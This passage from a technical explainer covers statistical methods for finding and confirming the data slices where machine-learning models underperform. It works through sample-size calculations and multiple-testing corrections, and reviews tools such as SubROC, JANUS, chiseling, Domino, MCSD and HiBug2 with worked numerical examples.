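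This check works only if the developer fixes the whole rule before opening the evaluation set, including every cut-off, the treatment of missing values and the definition of an error. Repantis and colleagues, for example, set numeric cut-offs for their benchmark tests at the median of the build set and applied the same numbers to the evaluation set. If a developer changes a cut-off from 42 to 43 after looking at the evaluation errors, the new rule has to be tested on new data.

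The developer still has to correct for the slices tested on the evaluation set, but not for those the search discarded. With ten slices, the Bonferroni correction requires a *p*-value below 0.005, which is far easier to reach than the cut-off needed to correct for every candidate in a large search.

### What splitting costs

Rows kept for evaluation can't help the search, and a small slice needs a large evaluation set. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of rows needed to tell one error rate from another:

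*n* = ((*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

Here *p*₀ is the model's overall error rate, treated as known, and *p*₁ is the true rate in the slice. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the weakness, *z*₂ is 0.842. With an overall rate of 10% and a slice rate of 20%,

*n* = ((1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1)² ≈ 69

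If the slice covers 5% of the data, an evaluation set needs about 1,400 rows to contain 69 of them. Smaller slices and smaller differences need far more:

| True error rate in the slice | Rows needed in the slice | Evaluation rows if it covers 5% | Evaluation rows if it covers 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 253 | 5,060 | 25,300 |
| 20% | 69 | 1,380 | 6,900 |
| 30% | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |

These figures are slightly too low because the formula uses a normal approximation. In a slice of 69 rows, an exact test requires at least 12 errors, and a slice with a true error rate of 20% would have that many only 75% of the time. NIST recommends adding one divided by the difference in error rates, which is ten rows here. With 79 rows, the exact test has 82% power.

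The error rate from the build set is a poor basis for this calculation. A slice with 12 errors in 50 build rows has an observed error rate of 24%, which shrinkage reduces to 17%. A developer who plans for 24% would collect 38 rows. If the true rate is 17%, those 38 rows would give only about 43% power, and reaching 80% power would take 134 rows.

Labelling is often the expensive part, but a developer can label far fewer rows than they collect. A slice rule needs only feature values, so they can run it on 1,400 unlabelled rows and pay for labels on only the 69 or so that match. This is safe because the choice of rows doesn't depend on the model's errors. *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) applies the same principle to clinical trials. Its method chooses which patients to keep for testing without looking at which treatment they received, and it had more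 power than random splitting in the paper's simulations.

Another way to recover some of the lost power is to search one half of the data and test on the other, then swap the halves and combine the results. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses this technique, called cross-fitting, and requires the fitted procedure to be stable. This requirement is hard for a slice finder to meet, because it may return different rules from the two halves. If it does, the combined result would be evidence that the search tends to find weak slices, but not that any particular slice is weak.

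Splitting the data can also reduce a search over too many groups to test individually to a single test. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding groups on which a model gets worse after a move to a new setting, such as another hospital. SHIFT uses part of the data to learn one candidate group and tests only that group on the rest. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each setting, split in half, it detected a change in how the features related to the outcome 56% of the time, and a change in the mix of examples 94% of the time. The test can miss a real problem if the candidate group poorly matches the affected group.

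### SubROC

SubROC, the search based on AUC, tries to send better candidates to the test. Its basic score is the model's overall AUC minus its AUC in the slice. The full version multiplies this gap by two weights:

score = sizeᵃ × balanceᵇ × (overall AUC − slice AUC)

Balance is the number of examples in the smaller class divided by the number in the larger one. The main experiments set both *a* and *b* to 1. With these settings, a slice of 25 rows with one negative example and an AUC gap of 0.9 scores 25 × 0.042 × 0.9 = 0.94. A slice of 2,000 rows with a balance of 0.5 and a gap of 0.05 scores 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 50.

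SubROC then subtracts from each slice's score the highest score of any broader slice that contains it. Suppose half of the 2,000-row slice has the same balance and a gap of 0.08. Its score is 40, which becomes −10 after subtracting the 2,000-row slice's score of 50. A slice with the same balance but half the rows needs more than twice the broader slice's gap to stay on the list. The subtraction removes many near-duplicates, but also narrow slices that are only moderately worse than the broader slices containing them.

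*SubROC* splits each dataset into quarters for training, searching, testing and evaluating the final results. The last quarter is useful because the test selects slices with high observed error rates, which biases the estimates for those that pass upward. In the earlier example, a slice passes if it has at least 12 errors in 69 rows. Slices with a true error rate of 20% that pass have an average observed rate of 22%, and a slice with a true rate of 15% can pass only if its observed rate is at least 17.4%. Evaluating the slices on a fourth set of data avoids this bias, but leaves only a quarter of the records for each step.

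The paper compares the basic score with the full version on several datasets. Size and gap are averages for the top five slices:

| Dataset | Records | Basic: size | Basic: AUC gap | Basic: passed | Full: size | Full: AUC gap | Full: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 | 77 of 100 |
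| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 | 38 of 100 |
| Credit approval | 690 | 29 | 0.64 | 0 of 5 | – | – | 0 of 41 |

The full version finds slices that are far more likely to pass, but they are broad, and the model does only slightly worse on them. A developer who learns that a model's AUC is 0.06 lower on half the population can rely on that finding but has few clues about the cause.

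Size probably explains much of the improvement. The researchers also tried a measure called average ranking loss, which counts how many negative examples the model ranks above each positive one. This count grows with the size of the slice, so even the basic search returned large slices, averaging 8,000 people on Census and 4,614 on Adult, and all ten passed. But searches using this measure found no slices on bank marketing or credit default.

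To check that the search could find a known weakness, the researchers reversed the model's ranking of a slice of 54 people in Adult, which cut its AUC there from 0.90 to 0.10. With the AUC score, the full version put slices closely matching these people at the top of its list of ten, while the basic version missed them. Searches using average ranking loss or a score based on precision and recall also missed them. An AUC of 0.10 is an extreme failure, so this test provides little evidence about whether the search can find milder ones.

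### JANUS

Repantis and colleagues call the procedure behind their language-model audit JANUS. It checks a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and someone has to write that list without looking at the errors in either half of the data. It then works as follows:

1. On the build half, compute the lift of each property.
2. Make decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling each one's yes/no labels among the examples. A decoy has the same support as the original, but no real connection to the errors.
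3. Use the decoys to choose a minimum lift.
4. On the evaluation half, confirm a property if its lift has the same sign as before and is at least 10 points.

The minimum lift is the lowest one at which the estimated share of false findings is no more than 10%:

estimated share = (properties ÷ decoys) × decoys that reach the minimum ÷ properties that reach it

Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 6 properties and 8 decoys have lifts of at least 25 points in either direction. At the decoys' rate, we would expect 10/200 × 8 = 0.4 properties to have lifts this large by chance. The estimated share of the 6 properties that are due to chance is 0.4/6, or about 7%, so 25 points is an acceptable minimum.

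#### What it confirmed

In the controlled task with linked tables, JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. Five involve long lookup chains, so they are evidence of a single weakness. The sixth is a strength, since the error rate was 22.5% when the needed rows came late in their tables and 50% otherwise. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 200 random splits of the same answers, JANUS confirmed the long-chain property every time and the least stable of the six 132 times.

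JANUS was also applied to Claude Haiku 4.5's answers on two public benchmarks. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 44% of 150 wrong. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the model got 51% wrong on 115 questions from the benchmark's short category. JANUS confirmed no properties on either benchmark because none passed the decoy stage.

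On the same answers, SliceLine returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. The 55% is not far above the 44% average. The 93% would be a serious weakness if it held up, but SliceLine had searched all the answers, so none were left to check it on. The JANUS result doesn't refute these groups, because they combine several properties and JANUS tested the benchmark properties one at a time.

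In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, with a different split and a simpler decoy threshold, 20 of 34 properties had lifts of at least 10 points in either direction on the build half, but only one passed the decoy stage. Questions with a high density of named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the others on the build half, but only 5 points lower on the evaluation half. Selection exaggerates apparent strengths in the same way as weaknesses. The property's uncorrected *p*-value was 0.008, which rises to 0.28 after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for all 34 properties, so the correction would have rejected it without the evaluation half.

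#### False reports and missed weaknesses

To count false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which removed any real patterns, and ran the whole procedure on each shuffled dataset. They ran Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit on the same data, followed by the same evaluation check. They also simulated data with one real pattern, which raised the error rate from 40% by a set amount in about half the examples:

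| Setup | Properties | Decoys | False reports, JANUS | False reports, Benjamini-Hochberg | JANUS confirms a 15-point difference | Difference JANUS confirms about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 | 200 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The 8.5% for LongBench v2 comes largely from having too few decoys. If none of the 41 properties matters, their lifts look much like those of the 100 decoys, and a real property has the largest lift of all 141 up to 41/141, or 29%, of the time. When that happens, no decoy reaches that lift, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property passes. In the shuffled data, at least one property passed this stage 23% of the time. With 1,000 decoys, the rate of confirmed false reports fell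 from 8.4% to 3.7%.

The evaluation check removes only some of these false findings because it requires a minimum lift, not statistical significance. If a property unrelated to the model's performance splits 60 evaluation questions evenly, chance produces a lift of at least 10 points in the required direction about a quarter of the time.

JANUS also misses most moderate weaknesses at these sample sizes. If the true error rate on LongBench v2 were 15 points higher for long questions, JANUS would report the difference less than 4% of the time. An empty report is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no such weakness. By the researchers' planning formula, a true 15-point difference would need about 280 evaluation examples to pass the evaluation check 80% of the time, even before allowing for the decoy stage. A true difference of exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time,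 however large the sample.

Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six properties in the controlled task and none on the benchmarks. It also gave fewer false reports in all three setups, so these experiments give no reason to prefer decoys for a fixed list of properties. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better.

### Chiseling

Plain splitting wastes information. Once the search has ruled out part of the data, the test no longer needs the evaluation rows in that part, but the search doesn't use them either. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) describes a method that uses those rows to guide the search. Its main purpose is to find patients who benefit from a treatment, but it works for any average, including an error rate.

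To find a slice with an error rate above 10%, a developer would proceed like this:

1. Reveal the errors in a random part of the data, such as 20%, and hide the rest.
2. Train a model on the revealed rows to predict where errors are likely. The starting region is the whole range of feature values.
3. Shrink the region slightly, removing the part with the lowest predicted error rate, until at least one hidden row falls outside.
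4. Reveal the errors in the rows that fell outside, update the predictions and shrink again.
5. When the predicted error rate is above 10% everywhere in the region, test the hidden rows that remain inside.

The test is valid because only rows outside the region have influenced its boundary. The rows inside are independent of those rows, so they are still a random sample from the region. The developer can use any model to choose where to cut, and can change the model along the way, but can never put back a part once it is cut off.

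With 2,000 rows and a weak slice covering 5% of them, an even split leaves about 50 of the slice's rows for testing, while chiseling with 20% of all rows revealed at the start leaves about 80. If both methods found exactly the right slice, and its error rate were 20% against 10% overall, the power would be about 70% for splitting and 84% for chiseling. Chiseling would also have learned from about 1,920 rows, compared with 1,000 for splitting. But it starts with only 400, and an early mistake could permanently remove part of the slice.

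The developer can also test several regions while shrinking, by dividing the 5% error allowance among them. Each test's threshold is calculated given that the earlier tests failed, which makes it less strict than Bonferroni. If each answer is right or wrong and the rows are independent draws from the same population, the chance of reporting a region whose error rate isn't above the cut-off is at most 5% for any sample size.

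Cheng and colleagues mainly compare methods by expected utility rather than power. A slice's utility is its share of the data multiplied by the amount by which its error rate exceeds the cut-off, and utility is zero if the method reports nothing. A method can therefore score higher by finding a slice that is larger or has a higher error rate, as well as by finding one more often. In simulations with yes/no outcomes, chiseling's best result was 40% to 150% above that of the next-best method, which in each case had to split the data. The advantage was 20% to 59% in simulated clinical trials with varied treatment effects, and 13% to 40% when the prediction model had the wrong form.

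The regions can be hard to describe because their boundaries follow a machine-learning model. Cheng and colleagues also show how to restrict each region to one range per feature, which gives an ordinary slice rule. They applied this version to 36,501 responses to a US survey that asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". The second wording raised support by about 35 percentage points on average. With chiseling, they found a group of about 4% of respondents for whom the effect was significantly above 45 points, and the observed effect in that group was 50 points.

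### Using an evaluation set more than once

An evaluation set gradually becomes less reliable for confirming slices if developers keep using its results to revise them. Suppose it has 1,400 rows, 140 errors scattered at random, and 100 rules that each select a random half of the rows. For each rule, a developer learns only whether the selected half or the other half has more errors. The developer then makes a new slice from the 140 rows that fall most often in the worse half. About 25% of those rows will be errors, although the slice's true error rate is 10%, the same as for the rest of the data.

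This problem arises when earlier answers shape later rules. If the developer tests 100 rules from a fixed list, an ordinary correction can account for them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits what each answer reveals. For a slice, it could calculate the share of all rows that are in the slice and that the model gets wrong, once on the build set and once on the evaluation set. If the two shares agree to within about one percentage point, it returns the build figure, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the evaluation set. Otherwise, it returns the evaluation figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

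This suits an analyst whose findings usually hold up, which is seldom true of slice searches. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly objects that the method would quickly become unusable if many proposed findings were bad. With the theorem's constants, the guarantee also requires about 5.5 million rows for 100 checks accurate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. For 100 shares chosen in advance, a standard bound requires only about 1,700 rows for the same accuracy and confidence. The theorem covers the worst case, so Thresholdout may work well with far less data, but without the guarantee.

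Dwork and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule that suits slices better. The developer learns only whether each slice passes, and must stop after a set number of passes. With 20 checks and a limit of two passes, there are at most 211 possible sequences of earlier answers, so the chance of a false pass on the twentieth check is at most 211 times the chance for a slice named in advance. Keeping it below 5% requires a *p*-value cut-off of about 0.00024, which raises the number of rows needed in the earlier example from 69 to about 192.

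It is cheaper to collect all the candidate slices first, test them together once, and get new data for the next round.

### Judging a repair

The build set that exposed a weak slice can't fairly show whether a later fix worked. Suppose a slice has 12 errors in 50 build rows, although its true error rate is 10%. The developer retrains the model, and the new model's true error rate on the slice is still 10%, but it repeats only half of the old model's errors. On the same 50 rows, it will make about 6 errors where the old model was wrong and 2 where it was right, so the measured error rate drops from 24% to 16%. This is regression to the mean, since the old model's error count was high partly by chance and the new model repeats only some of those errors. The drop would probably be even larger if the developer had added the 50 rows to the training data.

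A fair comparison runs both models on the same new rows from the slice. Suppose the old model makes 40 errors on 200 such rows and the new model makes 25. The new model corrects 22 of the old model's errors and introduces 7 new ones. If the models were equally good, each of these 29 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and a result at least this favourable to the new model would occur about 0.4% of the time.

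A repair can also make a model worse outside the slice. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained on data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.73. But in one group where this retraining made the model worse, its AUC was 0.42 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.59), compared with 0.66 (0.47 to 0.84) for a repair that changed only the affected group and the demographic variables. The group was small, so this difference is uncertain. Choosing a group because one repair failed there also biases the comparison towards the other repair, unless the comparison uses new data.

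Finding the cause gives a developer evidence that doesn't depend on error rates alone. In another case, a model that predicts hospital readmissions was 15.4% less accurate for a large group of patients after it was moved to a second hospital. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the likely source. The researchers then found that this feature had been extracted differently from the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the extraction, the test for a group on which the model did worse because of the change in patient mix was no longer significant.

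## Slices in images and text

A search can combine a table's columns into slice rules, but a photograph has only pixels, and a rule such as "pixel 4,071 is dark" is no use to a developer. Image models still have weak slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites models that learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the chest drains doctors use to treat them, and so often missed the condition in patients without a drain. The patients' records may have no column for drains that a search could use.

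To find slices in images or text, a developer can convert each item into a list of numbers and look for clusters of errors among these lists, or use another model to label each item with attributes such as "background: snow" and search the resulting table.

### Grouping examples in a representation

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers, on the way to its answer. This vector is the input's representation, or embedding, and similar inputs tend to have similar vectors. Domino, the tool that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, usually takes its vectors for photographs from CLIP, a separate network trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP gives an image and a phrase that fits it similar vectors. Domino then works as follows:

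1. Compute a vector for every image in the build set, and compress long vectors to 128 numbers.
2. Fit 25 clusters. Each cluster has a typical vector, a spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of model predictions.
3. Keep the clusters where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels.
4. Average the vectors in each of these clusters, subtract the average for its most common class, and pick the phrase whose vector best matches the result.

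The probability that an image belongs to a cluster is proportional to

cluster size × fit of the vector × (share of its label × share of its prediction)ᵞ

where the two shares are how common the image's true label and the model's prediction are in that cluster.

Suppose a bird detector reports a bird in a photo of empty sky. In one cluster, 90% of the images are labeled "no bird", but the model predicted "bird" for 90% of the images. In another cluster, 90% are also labeled "no bird", but the model predicted "bird" for only 10%. If the clusters are the same size and the vector fits both equally well, the photo is 9 times as likely to belong to the first cluster as to the second when γ is 1. When γ is 10, the value used in the experiments, it is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely. γ has to be large because the vector contributes up to 128 numbers, which would otherwise outweigh the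 label and the prediction.

In step 3, Domino chooses clusters by adding up the gaps between the two mixes. The cluster of mistakes scores |0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9| = 1.6, and the other cluster scores 0. But a cluster of only errors would also score 0 if half were false alarms and half were missed birds, because the two mixes would match. Domino makes this less likely by starting each cluster with images of one kind, such as false alarms.

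Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases using photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. In each case they trained a model that was weak on a known slice, for example because the slice was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels. They fitted Domino on a build set and scored it on separate test data. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first out of thousands named the slice in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

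Sorting photographs by true label and prediction worked better than Domino when the weakness came from a misleading feature, like the chest drains.

### A floor and a ceiling on slice size

*The Spotlight* (d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier tool, Spotlight, which searches the space of vectors for a round, soft-edged region with a high average loss. The region must contain a minimum share of the build set, because otherwise it would tend to shrink around a few bad mistakes. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the recommended minimum of 2%, which is 100 images in a build set of 5,000.

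MCSD, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, sets a ceiling instead. It gives each example a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ *wᵢlᵢ* + λ Σ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*, with Σ *wᵢ* at most *αn*

Here *l* is the example's loss, *n* is the size of the build set and *α* is the largest share the slice may take. The value of *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if example *j* is one of the ten nearest neighbours of example *i*, and 0 otherwise. The second sum therefore favours slices whose members are close together, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Adding an example never lowers the total, so MCSD always fills the slice to the limit set by *α*. Yu and colleagues set *α* to 5% for build sets of fewer than 5,000 examples and 1% for larger ones.

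Both limits can mix ordinary images into a small weak group, and MCSD's can also cut off most of a large one. Suppose a build set has 5,000 images and the model gets 60% wrong in a group of 30, but 10% elsewhere. Spotlight's smallest allowed slice would contain those 30 images and 70 ordinary ones, with an error rate of about 25%. MCSD's slice would contain the 30 and only 20 ordinary ones, with an error rate of about 40%. If the weak group had 1,000 images, Spotlight could return all of them, but MCSD would return only 50.

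Both limits apply to each slice separately, while a size budget applies to all slices together. With a budget of 10% of the build set, ten MCSD slices at 1% each would fit exactly, but ten separate Spotlight regions would take up at least 20%, twice the budget.

Yu and colleagues show how the ceiling affects results on test images of people with blond hair. The model had to recognise the hair colour, and its accuracy on all of these images was 76.4%:

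| Ceiling | Accuracy in the slice |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46.2% |
| 1% | 19.2% |
| 5% | 33.8% |
| 10% | 48.9% |
| 30% | 67.7% |

Accuracy rises with slice size from 1% upwards because larger slices include more ordinary images. The smallest slice is an exception, at 46.2%. The search had only about 15 build images from which to learn what that slice looked like. The 46.2% is probably 6 correct answers out of 13, so the difference between it and 19.2% could be chance.

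#### Measuring coherence

A slice in a table is easy to describe because its rule is already in words. A cluster of vectors may have no common theme, so researchers want to measure its coherence. Yu and colleagues propose manifold compactness, the average number of a slice member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. With ten neighbours counted per example, a random 5% of the data would score about 0.5. On the blond-hair test images, MCSD's slice scored 8.09, Domino's 6.07 and Spotlight's 5.71.

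For groups that people can name, compactness rose as the group narrowed, as it should. In random samples of 150 from each group, it was 0.07 for everyone, 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. Variance, a more obvious choice, was higher for blond men than for blond people as a whole, even though blond men are the narrower group.

MCSD maximises compactness directly, so its high compactness score is not independent evidence that it finds better slices. Stronger evidence comes from 886 public test cases with known weak slices. Yu and colleagues took the ten test examples that each method ranked as most typical of its slice and counted how many belonged to the known weak slice. The share was 47% to 61% for MCSD, depending on the kind of slice, and 36% to 53% for Domino.

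### Writing the columns first

HiBug2, the tool by Chen and colleagues, starts with words:

1. Show a GPT model pairs of images from the dataset and ask how they differ. Also ask which features might confuse the model under test, such as those that make two kinds of bear look alike.
2. List the allowed tags for each attribute, and add to the list after looking at part of the build set.
3. Have the GPT model give every image one tag for each attribute.
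4. Run a lattice search on the table of tags.

The attributes cover the main object, the background and the whole image. Examples are whether an object is damaged, how cluttered the scene is and how sharp the picture is. Fixing the tags in advance keeps them consistent. An earlier version of the tool used "young", "teens" and "12" as tags for age, which could put similar people in different slices. Tagging takes up nearly all of the tool's running time. With 50 requests running at once, 10,000 images take about half an hour.

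The result is a readable rule, such as "white teddy bear, not holding anything", but it depends on the tagger's accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags won't change a slice's average. That is true of large slices, but HiBug2 accepts slices of ten images. If the model gets five of the ten wrong and two of those five are mistagged, removing those two lowers the slice's error rate from 50% to 38% (3 out of 8).

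Small slices can also have low accuracy by chance. On images of five bear species, HiBug2 found 1,086 slices where one model's accuracy was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy. If that overall accuracy was 78%, as in a later experiment with the same kind of model, about 5% of ten-image slices with no real weakness would fall that far below it by chance, or about 480 in a search of 10,000 such slices.

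Chen and colleagues also report two results that are harder to explain this way. They asked the GPT model to predict weak slices without telling it anything about the tested model's errors. Average accuracy on the 100 slices it predicted for the bear task was 18.4% below overall accuracy. Nobody had picked these slices for their errors, so selection can't have inflated the gap. In a repair experiment, they added about 500 training images, chosen from the weakest slices first. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% after adding random images. At least some of the slices must have been useful, though the experiment doesn't show which.

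### When the slicing function fails

The slicing function determines whether a new example belongs to a slice, as a slice rule does for tabular data. A function based on vectors can easily fit chance errors. In a set of up to 129 images, a flat boundary in 128 dimensions can separate almost any subset from the rest, so it could group errors that have nothing in common. A larger build set makes this harder.

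Yu and colleagues ran four methods on build data and measured accuracy on the test examples that best matched each slicing function. The fourth method, PlaneSpot, clusters examples by their position in a two-dimensional map of the vectors and by the model's confidence.

| Test data | All examples | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people | 76.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 68.4% | 33.8% |
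| People who aren't blond | 98.2% | 65.9% | 82.1% | 93.6% | 75.7% |
| X-rays of ill patients | 45.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 42.8% | 31.5% |
| X-rays of healthy patients | 91.0% | 64.9% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 63.3% |
| Toxic comments | 61.2% | 48.6% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 25.2% |
| Non-toxic comments | 90.9% | 91.0% | 87.9% | 96.5% | 60.8% |

On non-toxic comments, the model was more accurate on PlaneSpot's supposedly weak slice than on average, and its accuracy on Spotlight's slice was no different from average. Its accuracy on MCSD's slices was below average in every row, by 14 to 43 points. This may be because of how Yu and colleagues chose λ. They searched half of the build set, checked the slice on the other half, and kept the value that gave the most compact slice whose accuracy was still well below average.

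These slicing functions are suited to diagnosing a model on labelled data, but are of little use for choosing which new cases to send to a reviewer. The researchers searched each class separately, so anyone applying the slice of toxic comments must already know that a comment is toxic.

Domino's membership formula uses both the true label and the prediction. If a developer supplies both for new images, the formula tends to sort mistakes into the clusters of mistakes, so a high error rate there would be weak evidence of a real weakness. It is safer to determine membership from the vector alone before looking at the errors.

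### When the description fails

Developers usually act on a slice's description rather than on the slicing function, and the description can be wrong even if the function works perfectly. For example, someone who reads "the model misses stop signs in snow" may send a car to collect more photos of snowy roads.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and used Domino and PlaneSpot to find 40 weak slices of images showing airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. They also made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. Each participant saw the top 20 images from 12 of these slices or groups and described where the model underperformed.

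The researchers then collected up to 40 other photos that fitted each description. They ranked photos of the same object by how well CLIP matched them to the text, then checked down the ranking by hand. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 points lower than on photos of that object in general.

Of the 136 descriptions for which at least 15 photos were found, 70 (51%) were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

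How well a description matched the images had almost no relation to whether it was correct. Participants marked how many of the 20 images matched their own description, and the correlation between this number and correctness was 0.06. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the errors within a group and leave out the images the model gets right. Suppose a model misses the giraffe in 30% of 1,000 photos. In 200 of the photos the giraffe stands behind a tree, and the model misses 60 of those, also 30%. A tool could return 20 photos of giraffes behind trees, including 18 where the model misses the giraffe. A person would describe this slice as "giraffes behind trees", which fits every image in it, but the model is no worse at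 giraffes behind trees than at other giraffes.

Three people described each slice. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices found by Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one of broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different, a disagreement that a developer working alone would not see.

The percentages are approximate. With 40 matching photos, the measured gap in accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points, so a description with a true gap of 10 points would pass roughly one time in eight. The matching photos also came from the collection that the algorithms had searched, and may have included some of the errors that prompted the description, which would make descriptions look more accurate than they are. The researchers left out another 44 descriptions because they found too few matching photos, so the results provide little evidence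 about rare situations.

### Testing a description on everything that fits it

The remedy is to gather all the examples that match a description, including those the model gets right, and measure the error rate on all of them. SemSlicer, from *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), does this for text. The user writes a criterion in ordinary language, and a language model checks each example in the dataset against it. The selection doesn't depend on the tested model's errors, so it can't be biased towards them. If the user wrote the criterion after looking at errors in the build set, the examples should come from the evaluation set.

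Mistakes by the language model matter most when few examples fit the description. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts fit, and the tested model gets half of them wrong, compared with 10% of the others. If the language model finds all 100 but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it adds 99 texts that don't fit, which lowers the slice's measured error rate from 50% to about 30%. Reading a sample of the accepted texts would reveal the problem.

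GH-ESD, a newer method, checks whether errors become more common as a description fits better, instead of sorting examples into those that fit and those that don't. For example, the error rate might be 8% for the quarter of photos that fit "taken at night" least well, 10% and 14% for the next two quarters, and 25% for the quarter that fits best. This pattern supports the description without anyone having to decide when night begins. In the giraffe example, the error rate would stay at about 30% however well the description fitted. The trend still needs to be checked on new data.

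#### Descriptions from inside the model

*CB-SLICE* presents a method that takes its slice descriptions from the tested model itself. It works only with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then use those predictions to choose an answer. The method finds the concepts that most affect the answer when changed, and clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those concepts. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that matter most for membership.

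In one experiment, a model learned to tell landbirds from waterbirds using photos where the background usually matched the bird. It still classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so "landbirds on water" is too broad a description of its weakness. One cluster of its errors also had "medium size" among its concepts. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so the model is much more likely to misclassify a landbird on a lake if it also classifies the bird as medium-sized. Because the clusters contain only errors, a developer would still have to gather the correctly classified birds of this kind to calculate the model's error rate on them.

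The paper also shows that a slice's most typical images can be misleading. In the same experiment, 72% of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching slices came from the weak groups the researchers knew about, but only 17% of the images in the whole slices did. For the new method, the figures were 78% and 70%. A person who saw only Domino's top images would have written a description that didn't fit most of the slice.

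The user has to choose the number of clusters. *CB-SLICE* recommends trying several numbers and choosing from the range where the training loss stops improving. On a dataset of paired digits with two planted weak groups, both the loss and the match with the planted groups levelled off at about 5 to 10 clusters. The rule is practical because it doesn't require knowing the true slices, but one dataset is weak evidence for it. Training loss also tends to keep falling as clusters are added, even when the extra clusters fit noise, so computing the loss on held-out errors would be a better test.

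### Grouping questions by which models fail them

Saban's FailureScope groups tasks mainly by which language models passed or failed them, rather than by the meaning of their text. It started with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, coding and following instructions, and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models had failed. Each task's vector consists mostly of pass or fail results from 18 language models, with a small contribution from the task's wording. Clustering these vectors gave 25 groups, and GPT-5.4 named each one after reading five typical tasks.

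Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and used them to rank the missing model's weaknesses. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking. The correlation was 0.34 with 50 random tasks and 0.64 with 50 tasks spread evenly across the benchmarks. At 100 tasks, spreading them across the groups no longer had an advantage over spreading them across the benchmarks (0.74 against 0.76).

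These results concern new models on old tasks, and the groups' near-perfect stability score also came from resampling those tasks. The groups can't predict which new questions a model will fail, because a new question has no pass or fail pattern until someone runs the models on it. JANUS instead tests properties that a developer can check before running any model.

Some of the stability may come from how the data was built. For 626 of the 1,253 tasks, 12 of the 18 results were missing, and Saban filled them in with each model's average, so those tasks look alike on two thirds of their results.

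Some of these failures may not be real. Saban lists 836 tasks as universal failures. By the paper's counts, 453 of them come from MBPP, a set of 500 mostly basic programming problems, and only 4 come from HumanEval, a similar set of 164. A fault in the scoring or the instructions seems more likely than a real weakness that makes leading models all fail nine in ten basic problems in one set and almost none in the other. Such a fault would make the same group of failures reappear with every new model, and more training on basic programming wouldn't fix it.

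The names of the groups are less certain than the groups themselves. When a second model renamed the groups in an earlier version, its names differed from the first model's mainly in whether they attributed a group's errors to faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. A developer would fix these two problems differently.

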